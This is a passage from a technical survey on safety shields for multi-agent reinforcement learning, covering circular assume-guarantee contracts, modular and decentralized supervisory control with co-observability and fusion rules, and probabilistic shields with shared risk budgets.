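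Adalat and colleagues check all the promises at once instead. Each promise is a safety formula in LTL about events in the agent's local vocabulary, and each agent may rely on the promises of all the others. The check has four steps:

1. Verify that the promises together imply the global specification.
2. Translate each promise into a monitor with an error state.
3. Build the contract product, whose states combine a state of the whole environment with a state of every monitor.
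4. Start with the product states in which no monitor is in its error state. Keep a state only if it has a non-empty action rectangle whose joint actions all lead back into the current set, whatever the environment does. Repeat until nothing changes.

If the initial state survives, the contract is certified. In each surviving state, the program picks one such rectangle and gives each agent its part as a mask. For the beam, the state with both ends up survives because the rectangle that allows each robot only to grip leads back to it.

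Adalat and colleagues prove a soundness theorem, which guarantees that the system keeps all the promises of a certified contract, and therefore satisfies the global specification, as long as every agent obeys its mask. The proof is an induction over time, as with the pumps. The run starts in a surviving state, and every joint action that the masks allow leads to another surviving state, so no monitor ever reaches its error state and every promise holds. Simultaneous moves cannot cause the failure seen at the empty cell, because step 4 checks every joint action in the rectangle, including the one in which both robots enter.

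Certification does not test whether each agent can compute its mask from its own observations, so the designer has to check this separately or give the agents the extra information they need.

### What certification costs

A single joint action is already a rectangle, so a state survives exactly when a central controller could keep all the promises from there. Certifying a contract therefore means solving a central safety game with one monitor for each promise, so a circular contract does not reduce the offline computation.

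Ordered contracts avoid the joint game when each agent's promise concerns only a few variables. A designer can combine ordered and circular contracts by ordering groups of agents and using a circular contract within each group. The proof of the ordered theorem then treats each group as one agent, and each contract product has to cover only what its group observes.

### Choosing among certified contracts

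A specification can have several certified contracts that are equally safe but allow different rewards. One contract gives robot 1 the right of way at the empty cell and another gives it to robot 2, but only the first allows the joint action with the highest reward.

Adalat and colleagues collect certified contracts in a library before training. They prove in their second theorem that if some contract in the library allows every action of an optimal safe policy, then the best policy available under the library achieves the same return as that optimal policy. It cannot achieve a higher return, because every policy that obeys a certified contract is safe. The theorem does not guarantee that the library contains a contract that meets this condition. A contract whose masks allow only the optimal actions would meet it, but the designer usually does not know these actions before training.

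During training, a bandit algorithm chooses the contract. Such algorithms repeatedly pick one of several options whose payoffs are unknown. This one trains the agents under a contract for a block of five or ten episodes and records their average return. After trying every contract once, it picks the contract with the highest value of

μ + β√(log(1 + N) / n),

where μ is the contract's average return so far, n is the number of blocks trained under it and N is the total number of blocks. The second term favours contracts that the program has rarely tried, and β sets how much this counts. Older blocks have less weight in μ, n and N, because the agents' policies keep changing as they learn.

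The third theorem shows that switching contracts preserves safety if the agents switch only between episodes and each episode starts in a state that the new contract covers. All the agents must switch together. Otherwise each robot might follow the contract that gives it the right of way, and both could enter the cell. The agents therefore communicate between blocks to agree on the next contract, but they need not communicate during an episode.

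### Tests in six environments

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments, with three random seeds and a million steps per run. The table shows how many contracts the program considered, how many it certified, and whether the specification has a shield made of unilateral masks.

| Environment | Safety rule | Considered | Certified | Unilateral masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
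| Flatland (trains on one track) | no train ends up in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | no attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Connector (laying paths on a grid) | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| RWARE (a warehouse) | unloaded robots do not block a robot with a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 | no |
| Pressure Plate | the runner always has a way back until it reaches the goal | 2 | 1 | no |

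In Connector, an agent cannot force another agent off its reserved route. In RWARE, a robot with a shelf and the robot in its way may have to make compatible moves in the same step. In Pressure Plate, two holders keep doors open by standing on plates while a runner passes through, but the runner cannot stop a holder from leaving. The unilateral baseline for this environment therefore used a stricter rule that kept the runner out of the doorways, so the runner could not reach the goal.

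In the certified contract for Pressure Plate, each holder guarantees that it will not leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal. The runner relies on these guarantees, but the holders do not rely on any other agent, so an ordered contract would also work here. With the circular method, however, the designer does not have to find an order.

In the three environments with unilateral masks, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with the masks and approached the reward of a central learner under a central shield. The baselines did not include the split central shields of Melcer and colleagues, which would be a closer comparison because contracts and split shields both start by solving a central game.

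The tests were also small, with at most three agents in any environment. The platoon had two controlled cars, speeds of up to 2 and gaps of up to 20, whereas the tests of ordered contracts had nine controlled cars, speeds of up to 20 and gaps of up to 200. Training took about as long with contracts as with ordinary shields, excluding the time to build the library. In five environments, the program kept only one or two contracts stricter than the global specification, and in RWARE it kept none, so the bandit may have had little to choose from.

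### Finding the promises

Designers can often find promises by hand, starting from a failed attempt to compute a shield. If an agent has no shield without assumptions, its safety game shows how the others could force a violation, such as the crash from behind in the platoon. A promise that rules out this behaviour is a good candidate. The designer must then check whether the agent making the promise can keep it, possibly with the help of further promises. According to *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems (Full Version)* (2021), most algorithms for assume-guarantee synthesis need either assumptions from the user or a set of strategies constructed beforehand.

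A program can also enumerate candidate contracts. Adalat and colleagues build short formulas from each agent's vocabulary, with a nesting depth of at most two, and try promises with "always" before those with "next". In every environment except RWARE, the number of contracts considered is one more than a preset limit, so the search apparently stopped before it had tried everything. Most candidates fail, and in Car Platoon the program certified fewer than one in 500.

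Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute assumptions directly from a game in which two players take turns. They require an assumption to have three properties:

- It is sufficient, meaning that under the assumption the first player can win from every state where the two could win by cooperating.
- It is implementable, meaning that the other player can keep it whatever the first player does.
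- It is permissive, meaning that it excludes no run that satisfies the specification.

For a safety game, the algorithm finds all states from which the two players could stay safe forever if they cooperated. The assumption forbids only the other player's moves that lead out of this set. The running time is at most quadratic in the number of states. For parity games, the assumptions also use co-live moves and live groups, like the strategy templates described earlier.

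Suppose a runner and a holder take turns, and the runner must never be in the doorway when the door closes. The computed assumption is that the holder does not step off the plate while the runner is in the doorway. "The holder never steps off the plate" is also sufficient and implementable, but it is not permissive. A holder that must sometimes recharge elsewhere cannot keep this promise, even though it could safely recharge while the runner is outside the doorway. Anand and colleagues give a similar example in which a non-permissive assumption makes it impossible for both players to reach their goals. But a more permissive promise may require more information, since the holder has to know when the runner is in the doorway.

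When players take turns and share one safety rule, each can safely rely on the other to avoid moves that leave the cooperative set. Every state in the set has a successor in the set, so whoever moves next has an allowed move. This does not work when players move simultaneously. Neither robot's decision to enter the empty cell is unsafe on its own, so the computation cannot determine which should give way. Anand and colleagues left using their assumptions to synthesize several components to future work.

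Sometimes the designer does not know which other components the controller will interact with. In *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) attach a condition on the surrounding system to each output of a controller. For instance, a scheduler may assign a task to a processor only if that processor is not busy. Their program learns such conditions from a few example systems and verifies them for each new system. The method handles a single controller, but a similar check could help decide whether an agent's shield still works after another agent has been replaced.

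### When an agent breaks its promise

An agent that obeys its mask cannot learn to break its promise, but the promise can still fail because of a hardware fault, a modelling mistake or an agent that someone else controls. *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010) considers parties that put their own objectives first and harm others only as a secondary aim. Each party's guarantee holds as long as the others meet their own objectives, so it no longer holds if one of them sacrifices its objective to do harm.

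A promise to finish a task can also fail by chance. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) allows for this with contracts that each set a time limit and a required probability of success for one subtask. If the trained agents miss these requirements, the algorithm can adjust the requirements or assign the subtask to a different agent, and then trains further. In three benchmarks with five seeds each, the teams succeeded in every final evaluation. The contracts concern task completion rather than safety, and they assume that idle agents do not interfere with active ones.

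With an ordered contract, a broken promise affects only agents later in the order. If car 4 ignores its shield and hits car 5, car 5 and the cars ahead of it lose their guarantees. Cars 1 to 3 never relied on car 4's promise, so they keep theirs, provided car 4 does nothing the model rules out, such as braking harder than its brakes should allow.

A circular contract offers no such protection. The masks of Adalat and colleagues are defined only for surviving product states, and a monitor that reaches its error state stays there. So once an agent breaks a promise, the other agents have no certified masks, even if the breach did no harm. Suppose robot 2 has promised always to stay put, but enters the cell while robot 1 waits. The robots do not collide, but the contract no longer covers them.

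The designer can prepare for a breach by computing a backup shield for each agent that might fail. This shield restricts the remaining agents and treats the failed one as part of the environment. After a breach, the remaining agents switch to the backup shield if it covers the current state. They have to detect the breach and switch in the same step, because otherwise they could combine masks that nobody has checked together. This is difficult if some agents cannot observe whether the promise still holds.

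Backup shields cannot cover every state. If a holder in Pressure Plate steps off its plate while the runner is beyond the door, the runner immediately loses its route back. The designer could require the system to stay in states where it can survive the failure of any one agent. But in Pressure Plate, the runner could then never pass through a door, just as under the unilateral baseline.

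## Modular and decentralized supervisors

Decades before Bloem and others proposed shields, control theorists studied controllers that observe only part of a system and conflicts between separate controllers. They worked in supervisory control, a field whose foundations Ramadge and Wonham laid in 1987. Most of its concepts have close counterparts in safety games, and shield designers can borrow several of its tests.

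### Plants, events and supervisors

A discrete-event system changes state only when an event occurs, such as a machine starting a job. Its model, called the plant, is an automaton whose transitions are labeled with events. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a machine that can be idle, working or broken down. An idle machine starts working when it starts a job. It becomes idle again when it finishes the job or, if it breaks down while working, when it is repaired.

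A supervisor observes events and decides after each one which events to disable. It can disable controllable events, such as starting a job, but not uncontrollable ones, such as breakdowns. The designer also marks the states that represent completed tasks, such as "idle" for the machine. A system is nonblocking if it can always reach a marked state. This differs from the requirement that a shield always leave the agent an allowed action.

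A specification is a language, meaning a set of permitted event sequences. It is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn the beginning of a permitted sequence into something that is not the beginning of one. Every specification contains a largest controllable part (possibly empty), called the supremal controllable sublanguage. To compute it, a program combines the plant with an automaton for the specification, deletes the states that violate the specification and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

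1. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
2. Delete every state from which the system can no longer reach a marked state.

In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two machines put parts into a buffer and a third takes them out. The buffer must not overflow, but a supervisor cannot stop a working machine from delivering its part. It therefore disables further starts when the number of jobs in progress equals the number of empty slots, which in effect reserves a slot for each job.

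| Supervisory control | Safety game |
|---|---|
| plant | game graph |
| controllable event | action of the agent |
| uncontrollable event | move of the environment |
| supervisor | pre-shield |
| supremal controllable sublanguage | all runs that the most permissive shield allows |
| marked state | no counterpart |

Marked states are the main difference. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* with a coffee machine that can grind, brew and deliver. Without a supervisor, the machine may grind forever, but it is nonblocking because it could deliver a cup at any moment. Nonblocking therefore means only that a task can still finish, which is weaker than a liveness requirement that it will finish.

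A least restrictive supervisor exists because of this weaker demand. The liveness requirement that action a occur at least once had no least restrictive shield. If a only has to remain possible, the least restrictive supervisor allows both actions forever. In general, if two supervisors each keep completion reachable, a supervisor that allows everything either one allows does too, because every run can be completed under the supervisor that allowed it.

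Ehlers and colleagues translate the basic supervisory control problem into the problem of synthesizing a maximally permissive controller. But standard synthesis games cannot express the nonblocking requirement. According to *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025), this requirement calls for obliging games, which have higher complexity. In an obliging game, the controller must also leave the environment a way to reach its own goal.

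The same paper notes that players in a synthesis game take turns, while in supervisory control the environment may always act first. Suppose water leaks into a tank and the controller can open a drain. If the two take turns, the controller can open the drain in time. A supervisor can only permit "open drain", and any number of leaks may occur before the drain opens. A shield that is correct in a turn-based game may therefore fail in a system where other events can occur before the agent's action.

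### One supervisor for each specification

Wonham and Ramadge introduced modular supervision in *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (1988). The designer computes one supervisor per specification, and an event can occur only if all supervisors enable it. As with property shields, supervisors that are each correct may still block the system when combined.

The test for this uses a property of languages called nonconflict. Two languages K₁ and K₂ are nonconflicting if every sequence that is a prefix of a word in K₁ and of a word in K₂ is also a prefix of some word that belongs to both. So if a partial run can be completed to satisfy each specification separately, it can also be completed to satisfy both at once.

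Write K↑ for the supremal controllable sublanguage of K. The main theorem is that if K₁↑ and K₂↑ are nonconflicting, then

K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑ = (K₁ ∩ K₂)↑.

The two supervisors together then allow exactly what the best monolithic supervisor would allow. A companion result shows that two nonblocking supervisors are nonblocking together, meaning that tasks can still be completed, if and only if the sets of completed runs they allow are nonconflicting.

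To prove the theorem, suppose an uncontrollable event follows a prefix of a word in K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑. Since both languages are controllable, the longer sequence is still a prefix of a word in each. Since they are nonconflicting, it is also a prefix of a word in their intersection. The intersection is therefore controllable, so it is contained in (K₁ ∩ K₂)↑. Conversely, (K₁ ∩ K₂)↑ is a controllable sublanguage of both K₁ and K₂, so it is contained in both K₁↑ and K₂↑.

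Ramadge and Wonham apply modular supervision to a factory with a buffer and three machines, which have 27 combinations of states. The rules forbid overflowing the buffer or taking a part from it when it is empty, and they restrict the order of repairs. The monolithic supervisor has 96 states and 302 transitions. A few small supervisors, two of which only count, together have the same effect.

If every partial run counts as complete, two specifications never conflict, because any partial run they share is already a common completion. Pure safety specifications are of this kind, but property shields for them can still conflict because a shielded agent has to act, whereas a supervisor may disable every event and let the system stop. In the five-state system used earlier to show a conflict, two supervisors would let the system halt at s1, which breaks neither rule.

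Ramadge and Wonham also treat systems that run forever. Such a system is nonblocking if every partial run is the beginning of an acceptable infinite run. If all infinite runs are acceptable, nonblocking means that some event is always possible, which is what a shield needs.

### Two machines that need the same tools

Suppose two machines share a crane and a clamp, and each needs both tools for a job. Machine 1 takes the crane and then the clamp, and machine 2 takes them in the opposite order. A machine that finishes its job releases both tools. The supervisors can disable taking a tool but not finishing a job. The marked state is the one in which both machines are idle.

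One supervisor prevents the machines from holding the crane at the same time, and the other does the same for the clamp. Each is nonblocking on its own. But if machine 1 takes the crane and machine 2 takes the clamp, the crane supervisor disables machine 2's next step and the clamp supervisor disables machine 1's, so neither job can finish.

The crane supervisor alone would let machine 1 take the clamp next, because it does not track who holds the clamp. Machine 2 could likewise take the crane under the clamp supervisor alone. The sequence "machine 1 takes the crane, machine 2 takes the clamp" can therefore be completed under either supervisor alone but not under both together, so the two languages conflict.

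Adding a coordinator, a supervisor that only resolves conflicts, prevents this deadlock. Once one machine has taken its first tool, the coordinator stops the other from taking one until the job is finished. It needs three states: "free", "machine 1 busy" and "machine 2 busy". Each machine can hold zero, one or two tools, which gives nine combinations. The two original supervisors allow six, and the coordinator removes only the deadlocked one.

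This is deadlock removal for shields, with marked states added. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) cites a 2009 result by Su and others that such a coordinator can make any conflicting set of maximally permissive supervisors nonblocking without losing maximal permissiveness.

The coordinator, like the supervisors, cannot prevent uncontrollable events. *Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems Revisited* (2013) gives an example in which a coordinator that removes only the blocked states would have to prevent such an event. If an uncontrollable event leads to a blocked state, the coordinator has to intervene before the system reaches the state where the event can occur.

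Large systems may need several coordinators. The procedure in *Supervisor Localization for Large-Scale Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2017) arranges the supervisors in groups and adds a coordinator wherever a group blocks. It then breaks each supervisor and coordinator into local controllers, one for each controllable event.

### Checking for conflicts on a smaller model

A direct conflict check searches the product of all the components, which grows exponentially with their number. No method is likely to avoid exponential time in every case. *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2005) proves that deciding whether a plant made of several automata has a supervisor that achieves a given global specification is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory but most likely exponential time. Many verification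 problems for modular systems are just as hard, even for pure safety specifications, and calculating the control actions during operation does not make them easier.

Many practical systems are easier to check because most events involve only one component. Suppose each machine in the tool example performs 50 private processing steps while it holds both tools. Each machine then has 53 states instead of three, and the two together have 2,809 combinations instead of nine. The private steps don't affect who holds which tool, so a conflict check can hide them and search only the nine combinations.

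Hiding events can also hide a conflict. Suppose a machine internally selects one of two products, and one needs the crane first while the other needs the clamp first. If the model hides this selection, the machine appears able to use either tool next. In reality, it may already need the clamp when the rest of the system offers only the crane.

The abstraction must therefore be an observer, which means that if the abstract model can complete a task in some way after a partial run, the real component can complete it in a matching way after the same run. *On Algorithms and Extensions of Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2012) proves that if the abstraction keeps all shared events and is an observer for both components, a coordinator computed from the two abstract models makes the full system nonblocking. If the observer condition fails, the algorithm keeps more events visible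 until the condition holds. In the example, it would keep the choice of product visible.

*Combined Top-down and Bottom-up Approach to Multilevel Supervisory Control* (2015) extends the theorem from two components to any number. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune propose a different abstraction that preserves only the information relevant to conflicts, which could make the models even smaller. Komenda and Masopust's *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2023) uses a modified observer condition for supervisors that do not observe every event. This condition helps identify when local supervisors match a global one that is nonblocking and maximally permissive within a well-behaved class.

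### Supervisors that observe different events

Each modular supervisor can observe the whole plant, whereas each decentralized supervisor observes only some events and can disable only some. *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) studies when such local supervisors can enforce a global specification.

For pure safety specifications, local supervisors can achieve exactly the specified behaviour if and only if the specification is controllable and co-observable. Co-observability means that whenever a controllable event would violate the specification after a permitted run, at least one supervisor able to disable the event can tell that it must do so. For that supervisor, the event must not be allowed after any other permitted run that looks the same.

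For example, two supervisors control the same inlet valve, and each observes the level of only one of two tanks. The valve may open unless both tanks are full. When both are full, each supervisor observes that its own tank is full but cannot tell whether the other one is. Neither can disable the valve without also blocking it in situations where it may open, so the specification is not co-observable.

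This depends on how the system combines the supervisors' decisions. Prosser and others named such mechanisms fusion rules in 1997, according to *Do What You Know* (2021). The conjunctive rule, used so far, lets any one supervisor disable an event. The disjunctive rule lets any one supervisor enable it. The valve then works correctly if each supervisor enables it whenever that supervisor's tank has room. A third rule, exclusive or (XOR), enables the event if the two decisions differ.

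| The valve may open if | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule | XOR rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither tank is full | works | fails | fails |
| at most one tank is full | fails | works | fails |
| exactly one tank is full | fails | fails | works |

Each fusion rule suits one of these specifications and fails for the other two. Designers can choose a different rule for each event, as Yoo and Lafortune recognized in 2002. Later schemes let supervisors make conditional decisions, such as "enable if nobody disables", or reason about what the others can infer. These schemes do not help if the valve may open only when exactly one tank is full, because neither supervisor is ever certain, so neither has anything to infer from the other.

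The valve example also shows why there may be no best solution under the conjunctive rule. One co-observable specification allows the valve to open unless tank 1 is full, and another allows it to open unless tank 2 is full. Their union, which allows the valve to open unless both tanks are full, is not co-observable. The designer therefore has to pick one of the two specifications, just as one of the two robots at the empty cell had to have the right of way.

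*Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) defines relative coobservability, a condition stronger than coobservability. It is preserved under unions, so a largest solution exists, and the paper gives an algorithm to compute it. This solution may be stricter than necessary, but it can be more permissive than one based on conormality, an older substitute for coobservability.

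Communication is another remedy. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) lets supervisors exchange information about events so that the resulting language is co-observable by construction. For example, if supervisor 1 reports when its tank fills, supervisor 2 can decide on its own what to do with the valve. In *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control*, Komenda and Masopust note that some decentralized problems have no solution without such messages.

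The standard test for co-observability with two supervisors runs three copies of the specification automaton alongside the plant. One copy follows the actual run, and each of the other two follows a run that one of the supervisors might confuse with it. Schmidt's lecture notes give the test's complexity as the number of plant states times the cube of the number of specification states, which is a billion combinations for 1,000 plant states and 100 specification states. The time is polynomial in the size of the plant, but each additional supervisor needs another copy, and the problem is PSPACE-hard when the number of supervisors is not fixed.

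### Where algorithms stop working

Co-observability determines whether local supervisors can achieve *exactly* the specified behaviour. If they cannot, the designer may accept any supervisors that keep the system within it.

Finding local supervisors is easy if they only have to ensure safety, because they can disable every controllable event forever. If even that allows a violation, no supervisors can prevent it. This approach fails when the supervisors must also be nonblocking, because disabling everything may leave every task unfinished. Schmidt credits Tripakis with proving in 2004 that the search for local supervisors whose completed runs stay within a specification is undecidable if the specification is not co-observable. Shields can't disable everything either, because a shielded agent must always act. Melcer and colleagues avoid the open-ended search by splitting a central shield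 into local ones.

The fusion rule can make even the exact problem undecidable. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) derives this for when the designer may use any fusion rule. Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, proves that the problem is already undecidable with two supervisors that each contribute one bit and a fixed XOR rule.

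The proof uses the Thue word problem, which is to decide whether a given set of replacements can turn a word α into a word β. Each replacement is defined by a pair of strings, either of which may replace the other anywhere in a word. No algorithm can solve this problem in general. Yin builds a plant in which each agent sees its own version of a word. In some runs both agents see the same word, and in others they see words that differ by one replacement. In all these runs the fused answer must be 0, so the agents must give the same bit. In one other run, agent 1 sees α, agent 2 sees β, and the answer must be 1, so their bits must differ. The agents can meet these requirements exactly when no chain of replacements connects α and β.

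The conjunctive and disjunctive rules avoid this because, unlike XOR, they are monotone, meaning that if one supervisor changes its decision from "disable" to "enable", the outcome never changes from "enable" to "disable". *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) studies a related problem in which agents only have to judge whether a run is legal. It shows that an algorithm can check whether at least one agent can always tell if the run is legal. If so, each agent needs only finite memory.

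### What shield designers can use

Several works connect these results to reinforcement learning. Könighofer and colleagues list supervisory control among the techniques for deriving shields. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022), which claims to be the first work to bridge the two fields, allows some actions to be uncontrollable. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) uses a supervisor to restrict what an agent tries while it learns, but assumes the supervisor can disable any action. For systems that run forever, Schmuck and co-authors (2019) formally relate supervisory control to reactive synthesis, so that algorithms from one field can be used in the other.

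Designers of property shields can use the nonconflict test and its abstractions. They can mark a resting state, such as a parked robot, and check that the system can always reach it. If it can, and the shields allow some action in the resting state, the agent always has an allowed action. The test is sufficient but not necessary, because a system that cannot return to rest may still run forever. It works on the smaller, abstracted models, whereas the forward search for conflicts described earlier needs the full product.

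Marked states can also keep an agent's goal reachable. The simulated vehicle that Corsi and colleagues tested sometimes got stuck in a safe place. If the designer marks the goal, the shield forbids moves into places from which the goal is unreachable. This does not guarantee liveness, because the vehicle might still never go to the goal, and whether it can reach the goal may depend on how the environment behaves.

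Co-observability applies directly when several shields can each veto the same command, as with the inlet valve. It is not sufficient when each agent's shield restricts only that agent's part of a joint action. Suppose the two robots at the empty cell can observe everything, and the model treats each joint action as one event that either robot's supervisor can disable. The specification is then co-observable, because either supervisor can disable "both enter" and leave the other three joint actions enabled. Separate masks cannot do this, because they allow every combination of the actions they individually allow.

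## Probabilistic shields and shared risk budgets

The shields and supervisors described so far guard against every possible outcome, however unlikely, so none exists when no behaviour is completely safe. A probabilistic shield instead uses the transition probabilities of an MDP and accepts a small risk. But risks add up over steps, properties and agents, so limits on the individual parts may still allow a large total risk unless the designer sets them by dividing a shared risk budget.

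### Rating each action by its risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, rate an action by the lowest violation probability the agent can still achieve after taking it. Let V(s) be the minimal violation probability from state s over all policies. V(s) is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise it is the smallest value, over all actions a, of

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

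where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′.

Suppose the ground under the rover slips with probability 0.1 on cells 2 and 3. The safest plan on both cells is to climb, so V(2) = 0.1 · V(3) and V(3) = 0.9 · V(2) + 0.1. This gives V(2) ≈ 0.011 and V(3) ≈ 0.110.

| Cell | Risk of climbing | Risk of descending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.011 |
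| 2 | 0.011 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 1 |

A shield with an absolute threshold ε allows every action whose risk is at most ε. With ε = 0.02, the rover may descend from cell 1 but must climb from cell 2. On cell 3, neither action meets the threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library for such shields. When no action meets the threshold, the library allows only the least risky actions.

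Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold, which allows an action if δ · risk(s, a) ≤ V(s). With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. Some action always passes, but when V(s) is 0, any positive δ blocks every action that carries risk. The rule therefore forbids the rover to descend from cell 1 at a risk of 1%, yet with δ = 0.05 it allows a descent from cell 2 at a risk of 20%. All the benchmarks in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* had a risk-free policy, so the relative shield allowed no risk.

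Jansen and colleagues tested their shields, which looked ten steps ahead, on the arcade game Pac-Man. With one ghost, the share of training games won rose from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, it rose only from 1% to 7%, because the ghosts could still encircle the player despite the ten-step lookahead.

Accepting some risk can also help learning. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in wind, with a horizon of 20 steps. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a threshold of zero.

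### Why a limit on each step does not limit the run

A threshold of 0.001 permits a policy that takes a risk of 0.001 at every step. Over 1,000 independent steps, the probability of a violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The rover's risk accumulates in the same way. Each trip from cell 1 to cell 2 and back carries a risk of 0.011, and the shield with ε = 0.02 allows any number of trips. After 100 trips, the probability that the rover has ended up in the ravine is 67%.

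Könighofer and colleagues knowingly accept this. In their example, an agent moves through four states and in each can take action A, which is safe, or B, which fails with probability 0.1. The overall limit is also 0.1. Their shield allows B at every step because the agent could take A from then on, so an agent that always takes B fails with probability 0.34. A shield could remember earlier risks and allow B only once, but the researchers call such policies conservative and hard to compute. Forbidding B altogether works here, but in other systems a similar ban can leave the agent with no allowed action. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise sets its threshold for each action while "ignoring past risk".

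A per-step threshold ε does bound the risk of an N-step run if every step has an action that meets it. Since V is 1 in unsafe states, an action with a risk of at most ε leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most ε, so the whole run fails with probability at most Nε. Keeping the failure probability of a 1,000-step run to at most 5% this way requires ε = 0.00005, which rules out even a single trip to cell 2. The bound also no longer holds once the agent reaches a state like cell 3, where the shield must use an action above the threshold.

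In an endless run, any risk that keeps recurring eventually causes a violation with probability one. Designers therefore often limit the risk over a fixed period, such as a mission or the life of a battery.

### Several properties

Suppose one policy violates property i with probability at most dᵢ, for i from 1 to k. Then it violates at least one property with probability at most

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ.

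By the union bound, the probability that a run violates at least one property is at most the sum of the probabilities of violating each one. This holds even if the properties are not independent, because a run that violates several properties counts several times in the sum but only once in the probability of any violation. Three limits of 0.01, for example, keep the probability of any violation to at most 0.03. If each limit is fully used, the actual probability is 0.03 when no run violates more than one property and 0.01 when the same runs violate all three.

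The bound requires *one* policy that meets all the limits, and separate shields need not produce one. Suppose that after action a the agent must choose c or d:

| Choice after a | Risk for property 1 | Risk for property 2 | Risk of any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c or d, by tossing a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The shields for properties 1 and 2 both give action *a* a risk of 0, the first because the agent could continue with *c* and the second because it could continue with *d*. The two ratings add up to 0, but the total risk after *a* is 0.5 whatever the agent does. If both thresholds are 0.1, then after *a* shield 1 blocks *d* and shield 2 blocks *c*, so the agent has no allowed action.

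The same error can occur with several adversaries. To save time, Jansen and colleagues compute the minimal risk of a crash with each adversary separately. They treat the crashes as independent and combine the risks by the inclusion–exclusion principle, which for two adversaries gives p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. But each minimal risk is calculated as if the agent will devote its later moves to avoiding that one adversary. If c avoids only the first adversary and d only the second, both minimal risks for a are 0, and so is the combined risk. Combining the risks this way is harmless when the same evasive move is safest against every adversary.

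As with shields that allow no risk, the designer can repair the conflict by deleting the state after a and blocking a. With thresholds of 0.3, however, this would be too strict. Actions c and d each exceed one of the thresholds, so the two shields together still block both, but an agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin violates each property with probability only 0.25. To find this solution, a shield has to evaluate probability distributions over actions instead of one action at a time.

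### The exact calculation

Multi-objective analysis of an MDP determines which combinations of risks a single policy can achieve. For avoidance properties, the designer adds a flag for each property to the state, recording whether the run has already violated it. Suppose every run eventually ends. Let y(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, R(s, a) the reward, and pᵢ(s, a) the probability that this action violates property i for the first time. The best policy within the limits solves a linear program:

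- Maximize Σ y(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions.
- For every state s in which the run continues, Σ y(s, a) over all actions a equals the expected number of arrivals in s. This is Σ y(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s), plus 1 if s is the initial state.
- For every property i, Σ y(s, a) · pᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ.
- Every y(s, a) is at least 0.

The third condition is exact because a run can violate a property for the first time at most once, so the expected number of first violations equals the probability of a violation. The recovered policy takes action a in s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y(s, b) over all actions b.

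If the agent takes a in the example, then y(c) + y(d) = 1, and the limits require 0.5 · y(d) ≤ d₁ and 0.5 · y(c) ≤ d₂. These conditions have a solution exactly when d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0.5. Limits of 0.1 each cannot be met. With d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = 0.3, the agent must choose c with probability 0.6.

Solving the program takes time polynomial in its size, but k flags can multiply the number of states by 2ᵏ. With eight properties, a model with 1,000 states and four actions can grow to 256,000 states, and the program can then have more than a million variables. Properties with larger monitors add more states. If runs can go on forever, expected counts may be infinite, and the program needs extra steps to handle the states where the agent can stay forever.

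If only the total risk matters, the run can end at its first violation. The designer can then treat all the properties as one, with a single risk limit and no flags.

### Why someone has to divide the risk

The linear program yields one policy, whereas a shield should leave the agent a choice. A safety game has a most permissive shield, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state MDP has no shield that is safe and allows every safe policy.

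Suppose the risk limit is 0.5 and the agent enters room 1 or room 2 at random with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 0.5 and is safe, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent reaches room 1, the shield observes only the current run and has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2. It must therefore reserve the risk for one of the rooms in advance or split it between them.

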